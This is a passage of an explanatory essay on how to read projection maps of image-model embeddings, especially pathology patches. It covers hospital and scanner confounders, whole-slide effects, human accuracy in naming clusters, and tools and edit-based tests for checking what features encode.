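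A map can mix hospitals well and still lose some of the biology. On one set of TCGA classification tasks, SPECTRA lowered the scores in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points in those 20. The original models may have scored higher by recognising the hospital, or the fine-tuning may have removed useful information about the tissue. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish these explanations. The differently stained samples used in training are adjacent slices of tissue and don't contain exactly the same cells, so teaching a model to ignore every difference between them could teach it to ignore real biological differences.

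### Does the effect reach predictions for whole slides?

Diagnoses usually concern a whole slide, so a hospital effect in single patches might matter less once a model combines thousands of them. *HERO* (2026), a paper on a new pathology model, noted in September that robustness tests were still limited to patches. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whole slides in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, using six foundation models, four datasets and two ways of combining patches.

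Researchers trained classifiers on slides from two centres and gradually strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis, keeping the number of slides fixed. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. With equal numbers of slides from each centre and in each class, a V of 0.5 means that 75% of one centre's slides are malignant and 25% of the other's. The test slides always had a V of 0, so a classifier that relied on the centre would do worse on them.

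Accuracy fell across models and datasets as the link grew stronger. Averaged over the whole range of V and all four datasets, the best combination reached a balanced accuracy of 85%, while several others stayed below 70%. Combining patches therefore doesn't reliably cancel the centre effect.

Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard correction that estimates each centre's shift and scale in every feature and removes them. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of 48 set-ups. Applying it before drawing an overlay may therefore not make the map more accurate, even if the hospitals now overlap.

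The experiment has only two centres and two classes per dataset, and a V of 1 is an extreme case in which the training data give no way to tell whether the centre or the disease matters. Results can be better under less adverse conditions. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, reports encouraging performance from several models under controlled changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. An extractor can encode the scanner without harming a prediction, provided that training doesn't lead the classifier to use that information. A map of the same embeddings can still be misleading, because the projection doesn't filter out differences that are irrelevant to the prediction.

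### What the thumbnails reveal

Some confounders are easy to see. Pathologists usually stain tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour it purple and pink. If one side of an overlay is distinctly pinker than the other, the viewer should suspect that the features reflect which laboratory stained the tissue. Thick sections, pen marks and severe blur can also be visible.

Slight blur is harder to spot. If one scanner spreads an edge over four pixels and another spreads it over two, the edges will look the same when 512-pixel patches are shrunk to 60-pixel thumbnails, but the extractor receives the full-size patches. Viewing a few patches from each scanner at full size may reveal the difference.

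Colour normalisation, which adjusts the colours of each patch to match a reference image, can hide differences between hospitals from the viewer without removing them from the embedding. If researchers normalise only the thumbnails, the extractor still receives the original colours. If they also normalise the patches before extraction, the difference in hue may largely disappear, but the SPECTRA paper points out that such methods don't explicitly address differences in optics, resolution, compression or scanner software. Normalisation may also remove colour that matters for diagnosis.

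Evidence from PathoROB suggests that these remaining differences matter. According to Ebbert and Della Corte's summary, even combining stain normalisation with a correction of the embeddings did not eliminate the drop in performance across centres. A viewer who sees two clusters with the same colours on an overlay of normalised patches might conclude that staining can't explain the clusters and look for a difference in the tissue.

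The colours in Sankaran's breast cancer thumbnails represent cell types, so the thumbnails show no staining. Differences in tissue preparation could still affect which cells the original software detected and how it classified them. A technical difference would then appear in the thumbnails as a difference in cell composition.

To find out how much viewers miss, we could ask them to sort unlabelled thumbnails by hospital, before and after normalisation, and compare their accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the embeddings. For staining, measurements can supplement visual judgment. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulate stains with known, measurable properties, so they can link a change in a model's performance to a particular change in the stain. We could do the same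 for a map by restaining the patches digitally, extracting their features again, and measuring how far the patches move.

### Seven colourings of an electron microscopy map

Recording how each image was made is useful outside medicine too. In *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy*, Channing, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected 7,330 images of materials, mostly catalysts, from one electron microscope. Each image came with a record of seven settings, including pixel size, beam current and detector gain, which controls how strongly the signal is amplified.

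Channing and colleagues projected the embeddings of 733 held-out images with t-SNE and coloured the same layout by each setting in turn. Gain changed smoothly across the map, pixel size formed bands, and the two angle settings formed small pockets. Anyone who saw only one colouring could conclude that its setting organised the map. They warn that the layout also reflects the images' content, and that each gradient is only one factor among several.

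The gradients are expected because the encoder was trained to match images with their settings. In most overlays these settings would be confounders, but here they were the training target. The example is still useful because it shows that one layout can contain visible patterns from many variables.

It also shows that recolouring can't always separate them. For most of the images, the operators set the beam's convergence angle by choosing one of two apertures. The smaller aperture also blocked more of the beam, which reduced the current and darkened the image. When Channing and colleagues used a second model to simulate a larger angle, the image became brighter, which theory doesn't predict. They think the model had learned the link between angle and beam current. No two settings were strongly correlated across the whole dataset, so a table of correlations would have given little warning.

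### Recolour by source before interpreting the response

An analyst can check for confounders before looking at the response colours, while there is no interpretation to defend yet:

1. **List the source variables.** For tissue, these include the hospital, scanner, staining batch, scan date, slide and patient, as well as any differences in magnification, compression or preprocessing. Some codes need cleaning. In TCGA, each source-site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so colouring by the raw code would simply reproduce the cancer types. Codes for the same institution have to be merged.

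2. **Compare each variable with the response label in a table.** If 80% of one hospital's patches are malignant and 20% of another's, a map that separates the hospitals will also appear to separate the diagnoses.

3. **Redraw the map once for each variable.** The positions, axis limits and thumbnails should stay the same. Drawing the dots in random order prevents one hospital from covering another.

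4. **Measure the effect in the full embeddings.** We can test how well a classifier identifies the hospital or scanner of patients it was not trained on. To identify slides, it has to train on other patches from the same slides. PyPI's *croma*, a free software package, calculates the PathoROB index and the margin for each patch.

5. **Colour by the response within each source.** If tumour content changes from left to right among the patches from every hospital separately, differences between hospitals can't explain the whole gradient. In the example with two hospitals at the start of this section, the gradient would disappear, because malignant and benign patches would be mixed within each cluster.

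6. **Choose thumbnails from several sources in each region.** Three similar patches from three hospitals are better evidence of a shared tissue pattern than three from one. If a region contains patches from only one hospital, the caption should mention it.

The within-hospital check fails if one hospital supplied all the malignant patches and another all the benign ones. No colouring or correction can then separate disease from hospital, so the analyst needs both kinds of tissue from each hospital. If only the scanners differ, the analyst may just need to scan some of the slides on both machines and draw a line between each patch's two positions on the map. Lines as long as the gap between the supposed tumour and normal clusters would suggest that the scanner alone could have produced the gap.

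## From a group of similar patches to a claim about the features

Suppose the analyst scans some slides on both machines and finds that the scanner doesn't explain the gap on the map. One region is still full of patches with immune cells, so the analyst might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the features encode immune cells. The argument is that these patches lie together and share a property P, so the features encode P.

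"Encode" can mean two things here. In the weaker sense, an embedding encodes P if we could predict P from it. In the stronger sense, it encodes P if changing only P in a patch would change the patch's embedding. An extractor that responds only to small dark nuclei encodes immune cells in the weaker sense, because many immune cells have such nuclei. But if we lightened the nuclei in a patch, its embedding would change even though the immune cells were still there.

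The argument can fail even if both observations are correct. The patches may share other properties, such as dense packing or a lack of fat, and one of those may be the reason they are grouped together. P may be just as common everywhere else on the map. Or their position on the map may depend on something that viewers can't see in the thumbnails, such as a texture a few pixels wide.

### Properties that fit too many patches

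An overly general description is easy to choose because it fits every patch in the region. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds to the dogs and the cat, so the correct description is "pet".

| Description | Share of the neuron's images that fit | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap |
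|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who looks only at the images that activate the neuron can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" describes it better, because both fit every image. The two descriptions differ in overlap, which is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

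The same calculation works for a region of a map. Suppose the map has 2,000 patches, the region has 100, and 90 of those contain immune cells. If 1,800 patches on the whole map contain immune cells, they are as common in the region as in the rest of the map, and the overlap is 90/1,810, or 5%. If only 120 patches on the map contain them, the overlap is 90/130, or 69%. The thumbnails in the region would look the same in both cases.

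Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures on neurons with a known correct description. In one test, they made each description too general by randomly doubling the number of inputs that counted as fitting it. In another, they made it too specific by removing about half of the original fitting inputs. A good measure should fall in both tests, but only five did so reliably, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation. People looking at a cluster judge the share of the neuron's inputs that fit the description, and this measure never fell when the description became too general.

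Comparing the region with an equally large random sample from elsewhere is not enough either. Suppose all 100 patches in the region have P, and so do 5% of the other 1,900. Then 95 of the 195 patches with P lie outside the region, but if we draw 25 patches from each group, we will see P in all 25 from the region and in only about one of the others. Correlation failed the test for the same reason when half of the sampled inputs came from those that activated the neuron most.

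A description can also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in a language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated it suggested a simple concept, the meanings of song titles. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated the same neuron had nothing to do with song titles. If a region seems to show immune cells in one hospital's slides, researchers should therefore check it with slides from another.

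### How often people's descriptions are right

The closest controlled evidence comes from Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They used grids of images instead of overlays and studied where a model fails, not what its features encode. But their participants had much the same task as the reader of an overlay, which is to describe what the images in a program's grouping have in common.

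Johnson and colleagues trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five to study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, then formed groups of photographs in which the network often missed the object. Domino clusters CLIP embeddings. PlaneSpot clusters activations from the last hidden layer of the network under study, so its groups are more like the regions of a patch overlay. For comparison, a third set of groups contained errors chosen at random.

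There were 60 groups, each shown as a grid of 20 photographs with the errors marked. Fifteen computer science students, all with some knowledge of machine learning, saw 12 groups each. For each group they wrote one description of where the network does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the photographs that fitted it. This produced 180 hypotheses, three per group.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched the test photographs for up to 40 that matched the description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. They found enough matching photographs (at least 15) for 136 hypotheses.

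| Groups | Correct hypotheses | Matching photographs out of 20, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| All | 51% | |

Both algorithms' groups had significantly more matching photographs than the random errors, but only Domino's led to significantly more correct hypotheses.

More troubling for overlays, a good fit did not make a hypothesis more likely to be right. For the groups from the two algorithms, the number of matching photographs had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the drop in accuracy and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all of these groups.

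Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms search for errors. A group might contain 20 snowy photographs in which the network missed the skis but leave out hundreds of other snowy photographs in which it found them. Most overlays don't select patches by error, so they avoid this problem. But viewers often draw a region's boundary around patches that look alike, which can also leave out similar patches elsewhere on the map.

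The three readers also disagreed about what they saw. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. Expertise may not solve this, since the pathologists who labelled activation atlases often disagreed too.

The 51% figure depends on the 20-point threshold and on how the researchers searched for photographs, so we shouldn't treat it as the success rate for reading overlays. In a small trial with five descriptions, the network's accuracy on matching photographs was 47% with one search method and 30% with another. The main conclusions held with either method, but the exact percentages are less certain.

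### Naming what is in an image

Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, studied how people describe images that nobody has grouped for them. Twenty participants explored the same 100 generated photographs of people at work and wrote down what made them similar or different. After the researchers merged synonyms, 343 concepts remained. About 60% of these were each named by only one person. Fifteen participants named the most common concept, "male". Eleven concepts, including tattoos and a siren, did not appear in any of the photographs, so some participants apparently wrote down what they expected to see.

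Eschner and colleagues then projected CLIP embeddings of the photographs with UMAP and measured which concepts formed visibly separate groups. Only 32 of the 343 concepts did, and the clearest were mostly work settings, such as a doctor's office. So a property that people readily name often doesn't separate images on a map.

A property that doesn't form a separate group on the map may still be in the embedding. Eleven people named glasses, which didn't form such a group. Yet CLIP tended to give photographs with glasses a higher similarity to the word "glasses", so its embeddings contain some information about them. The study didn't test whether people's claims about features are correct, but it shows that the absence of a group on the map is weak evidence that the features don't encode a property.

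### When one name is not enough

A correct description can cover only part of what a feature responds to. Sankaran's learned features often correlated with several settings of the artificial microscope images at once. These correlations come from 2,000 images and two retrained versions of each extractor. Features from the convolutional network and the autoencoder fell into fairly distinct clusters, each correlated with several settings. The correlations of the random features changed more gradually from one feature to the next.

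Sankaran drew each setting at random from its own range, so correlations between the settings are unlikely to explain this mixing. It must come largely from how the settings affect the images and how the extractors respond. In real tissue, the data might also contribute to such mixing, since crowded patches may tend to have smaller cells.

Bandwidth and roughness, the two settings that the features could not tell apart, show how this can happen. In the simulated landscapes, the bandwidth α controls how far the hills extend, and higher values of the roughness setting ν make the surface smoother. The correlation between the heights at two points a distance d apart is

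exp(−d/α) for ν = 0.5

(1 + √3 d/α) exp(−√3 d/α) for ν = 1.5

With α = 2 and ν = 0.5, points one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61. Raising ν to 1.5 increases it to 0.78, and so does doubling α to 4 with ν unchanged. A feature that responds to how similar neighbouring spots are would therefore rise equally in both cases. A viewer who named its axis "size of the clumps" would account for the effect of α but miss the effect of ν.

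Each of these correlations involves only one feature, so a combination of features could still separate the two settings. If one feature equaled α + ν and another α + 2ν, their difference would be ν. Predicting each setting from all the features together would test this.

### Checking the description on other patches

A simple safeguard is to write the description using half of the patients and test it on the other half. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend using separate data to form and evaluate an explanation, to avoid overfitting. Two separate t-SNE or UMAP runs would give different layouts, so it is easier to project all the patches together and hide the second half's pictures until the description and the region's boundary are fixed. Someone who can't see the patches' positions then records which of the hidden patches have P.

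Suppose there are 1,000 hidden patches, 50 of them in the region. P appears in 40 of these 50 (80%) and in 95 of the other 950 (10%). P is clearly typical of the region, so the description has passed one test. But of the 145 patches that are in the region, contain P, or both, only 40 are both. The overlap is only 28% because most patches with P are elsewhere. The next step is to find out how the 40 differ from the 95. The 40 might all come from two patients, or they might combine P with something else, such as dense packing.

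The most useful patches are those that contradict the description. Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools for checking such hypotheses retrieve examples that resemble the supporting ones, and suggest looking for counter-evidence instead. Patches that lie in the region but lack the described property may point to a broader one. For example, if dead tissue lies among the immune-rich patches, the features may respond to small dark specks, which both can contain. Patches that have the property but lie far from the region suggest that the description is too general.

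An intruder test checks whether the patches in a region share a property that people can recognise. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 participants answered questions that included finding the odd one out among five images and naming what a set of images showed. For an overlay, we could show people four patches from the region and one from a neighbouring region, without their positions. Someone guessing would be right 20% of the time. A high score would mean that people can see a difference between the regions, but they could still give it the wrong name.

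### Measuring the property

If P is "many immune cells", we can count the immune cells in every patch instead of judging thumbnails. We can then test whether the full embedding predicts this count for patients left out of the fit, as we would for a response label. If it does, the features encode P in the weaker sense. If patches with many immune cells also tend to have more cells overall, we can repeat the test among patches with similar total counts. If the embedding no longer predicts the immune count, the features may only reflect how crowded a patch is.

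Treating P as a matter of degree also helps. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding where models fail, scores each object in an image from 0 to 1 for how well it matches a hypothesis, and looks for errors that rise steadily with the score. On an overlay, patches with 10%, 30% and 60% immune cells should lie progressively closer to the immune-rich region. If the 10% and 30% patches are mixed together and only the 60% patches are separate, the features may respond to something that appears only in very dense infiltrates.

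With several measured properties, software can search for those that match regions of the map. Poličar and Zupan (2024), in *VERA*, do this in four steps:

1. Divide the values of each property into ranges, such as few, some and many immune cells.
2. Estimate how densely the points in each range lie across the map, and outline the areas where the density exceeds a quarter of its maximum.
3. Merge outlines of adjacent ranges that largely overlap. If a property ends up with a single outline around the whole map, discard it.
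4. Rank the remaining properties, favouring outlines that overlap little and contain mostly points in the stated range.

Step 3 removes many properties that are equally common everywhere. The program can then show how one property varies across the map, or list the properties typical of each region.

In a study with 57 students, 93% of answers were correct with VERA's figures and 91% with an interactive data-analysis program, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students were faster with VERA, taking 21 minutes instead of 29 for one set of questions and 15 instead of 23 for another. Three quarters of them found it more informative to see how a property varied across the map than to read a list for each region, but overlays usually encourage reading region by region.

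The study used tables with named columns, such as flower measurements and employee records, so it tested how well people read a map, not whether they understand a network's features. Poličar and Zupan leave images to future work. To use VERA on tissue patches, we would first have to measure properties such as cell counts, nuclear size and colour, because VERA can't identify a property that nobody has measured.

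Lai, Heiter and colleagues (2025), in *InfoClus*, divide the map into groups and explain each group by the properties whose distribution differs most from that of the whole dataset. For a group of n points, a property's score is

n × Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the share of the group with each value of the property, q is the share of the whole dataset, and the sum runs over all values. In the earlier example, 90 of the region's 100 patches contained immune cells. If 90% of all patches do too, the score is 0. If only 6% do, it is about 221.

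Both methods count patches rather than patients, so a region whose patches come mostly from one tumour could get a high score for any peculiarity of that tumour.

### Which features put a patch where it is

VERA and *InfoClus* relate regions to properties that people have measured. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates which columns of the embedding determine a patch's position. t-SNE has no formula that turns an embedding into coordinates, so *FADEx* approximates the map around each patch with a linear one.

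Let z be the patch's embedding and m its position on the map. For each of its nearest neighbours l in the embedding, the method compares the two differences and looks for a table J, with two rows and one column per feature, such that

m_l − m ≈ J (z_l − z)

Closer neighbours count more, and a penalty on large entries keeps the fit stable. Column j of J then shows in which direction the patch would move on the map if feature j rose slightly. To get a single importance score for each feature, the method takes the singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ and calculates

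φ_j = |v_1j z_j| + (λ₂/λ₁) |v_2j z_j|

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the larger and smaller singular values, and v_1j and v_2j are feature j's entries in the first two columns of V.

For example, suppose z = (3, 4, 5) and

J = [2, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0]

The singular values are 2 and 1, and the scores are 3, 2 and 0. The third feature has the highest value in the embedding but no effect on the position.

Multiplying by z_j can hide cases where a patch's position depends on a feature it lacks. If the first feature were 0 in this patch, its score would also be 0, even though a small increase in it would move the patch further than the same increase in any other feature.

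Meneses and colleagues checked the linear approximation by fitting it to 70% of a point's neighbours and predicting the direction of the others on the map. This worked well when they used a suitable number of neighbours, usually about a tenth of the dataset. They also removed the 15 highest-scoring of 64 features from images of handwritten zeros and ran the projections again. With UMAP, many of the zeros scattered among other digits, and with t-SNE they mixed with the eights. The high-scoring features evidently mattered for the layout.

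They then applied the method to photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained VGG16, a standard image network, on 1,000 photographs, took 512 averaged activations from its last convolutional layer, and projected them with t-SNE. For selected photographs, they drew a heatmap of where the ten highest-scoring features responded. Faces mattered most in many of the photographs. One cat appeared among the dogs, and the heatmaps for that cat and a nearby dog both highlighted the legs. Some small clusters contained both cats and dogs behind grids or wire fences, and their heatmaps highlighted the wire.

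A viewer would probably have noticed the fences on an ordinary overlay. The legs are more interesting, because a cat among dogs gives the viewer few clues about what the images have in common. But the legs are also a less certain explanation. The activations form a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell of the heatmap covers 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph and could include the floor as well as a leg. People also chose the name "legs" for a highlighted area, so it can be wrong in the same ways as a name for a cluster.

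The scores explain the projection but not necessarily the network, because a feature can determine where t-SNE places a photograph without affecting whether the network classifies it as a cat. Meneses and colleagues think that largely the same features affect both placement and classification in their example, but they say this needs further investigation.

### Changing the property and embedding the patch again

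To test whether the features encode P in the stronger sense, we have to change P and see whether the embedding changes. The breast cancer patches are convenient for this because each pixel is a code for a cell category. We could recode some immune cells as tumour cells, run the patch through the extractor again, and measure how far its embedding moves.

Almost any edit will move the embedding somewhat, so the test needs a control. We could recode the same cells from one immune category to another, which changes the same number of pixels without changing the balance of tumour and immune cells. If the first edit moves the embedding by 6 units and the control by 2, the extractor is more sensitive to the difference between tumour and immune cells than to the difference between those two immune categories. If both move it by 6, the result weakens the claim about tumour and immune cells.

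A similar edit can test whether the features encode how cells are arranged. Take a patch with a clean border between tumour and immune cells, and shuffle the categories among the cells. The numbers of tumour and immune cells stay the same, and so does the response label *y*, but the border disappears. If the embedding hardly moves, the extractor can't be what separates mixed tumours from compartmentalized ones, however neatly the thumbnails seem to line up. (Cells differ in size, so the shuffle should swap cells of similar size to keep the pixel shares roughly constant.)

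These changes are best measured in the full embedding. On a PCA map, we can also plot the edited patch by projecting its new embedding onto the original directions. Standard t-SNE cannot place a new point on an existing map, and rerunning it with the edited patch could move all the other points. We can instead check whether the edited patch's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding still come from the same region.

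Photographs are harder to edit cleanly. Covering an object with a grey shape adds an outline that the network may respond to, so the control should place the same shape over a part of the picture without P. Replacing the object with realistic background avoids the outline but may change other things, such as the lighting. Adding P to a patch from elsewhere is a useful second test, much like pasting a baseball into photographs of whales to test an activation atlas.

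For the photographs of cats and dogs, we could paint out the wire fence in some and add one to others. If the photographs that lose a fence leave the fence cluster and those that gain one join it, while the controls stay where they were, the features very likely respond to the fence. If a photograph of a cat stays in the cluster after its fence is removed, the photographs there must have something else in common, perhaps the concrete floor or dim light of an animal shelter.
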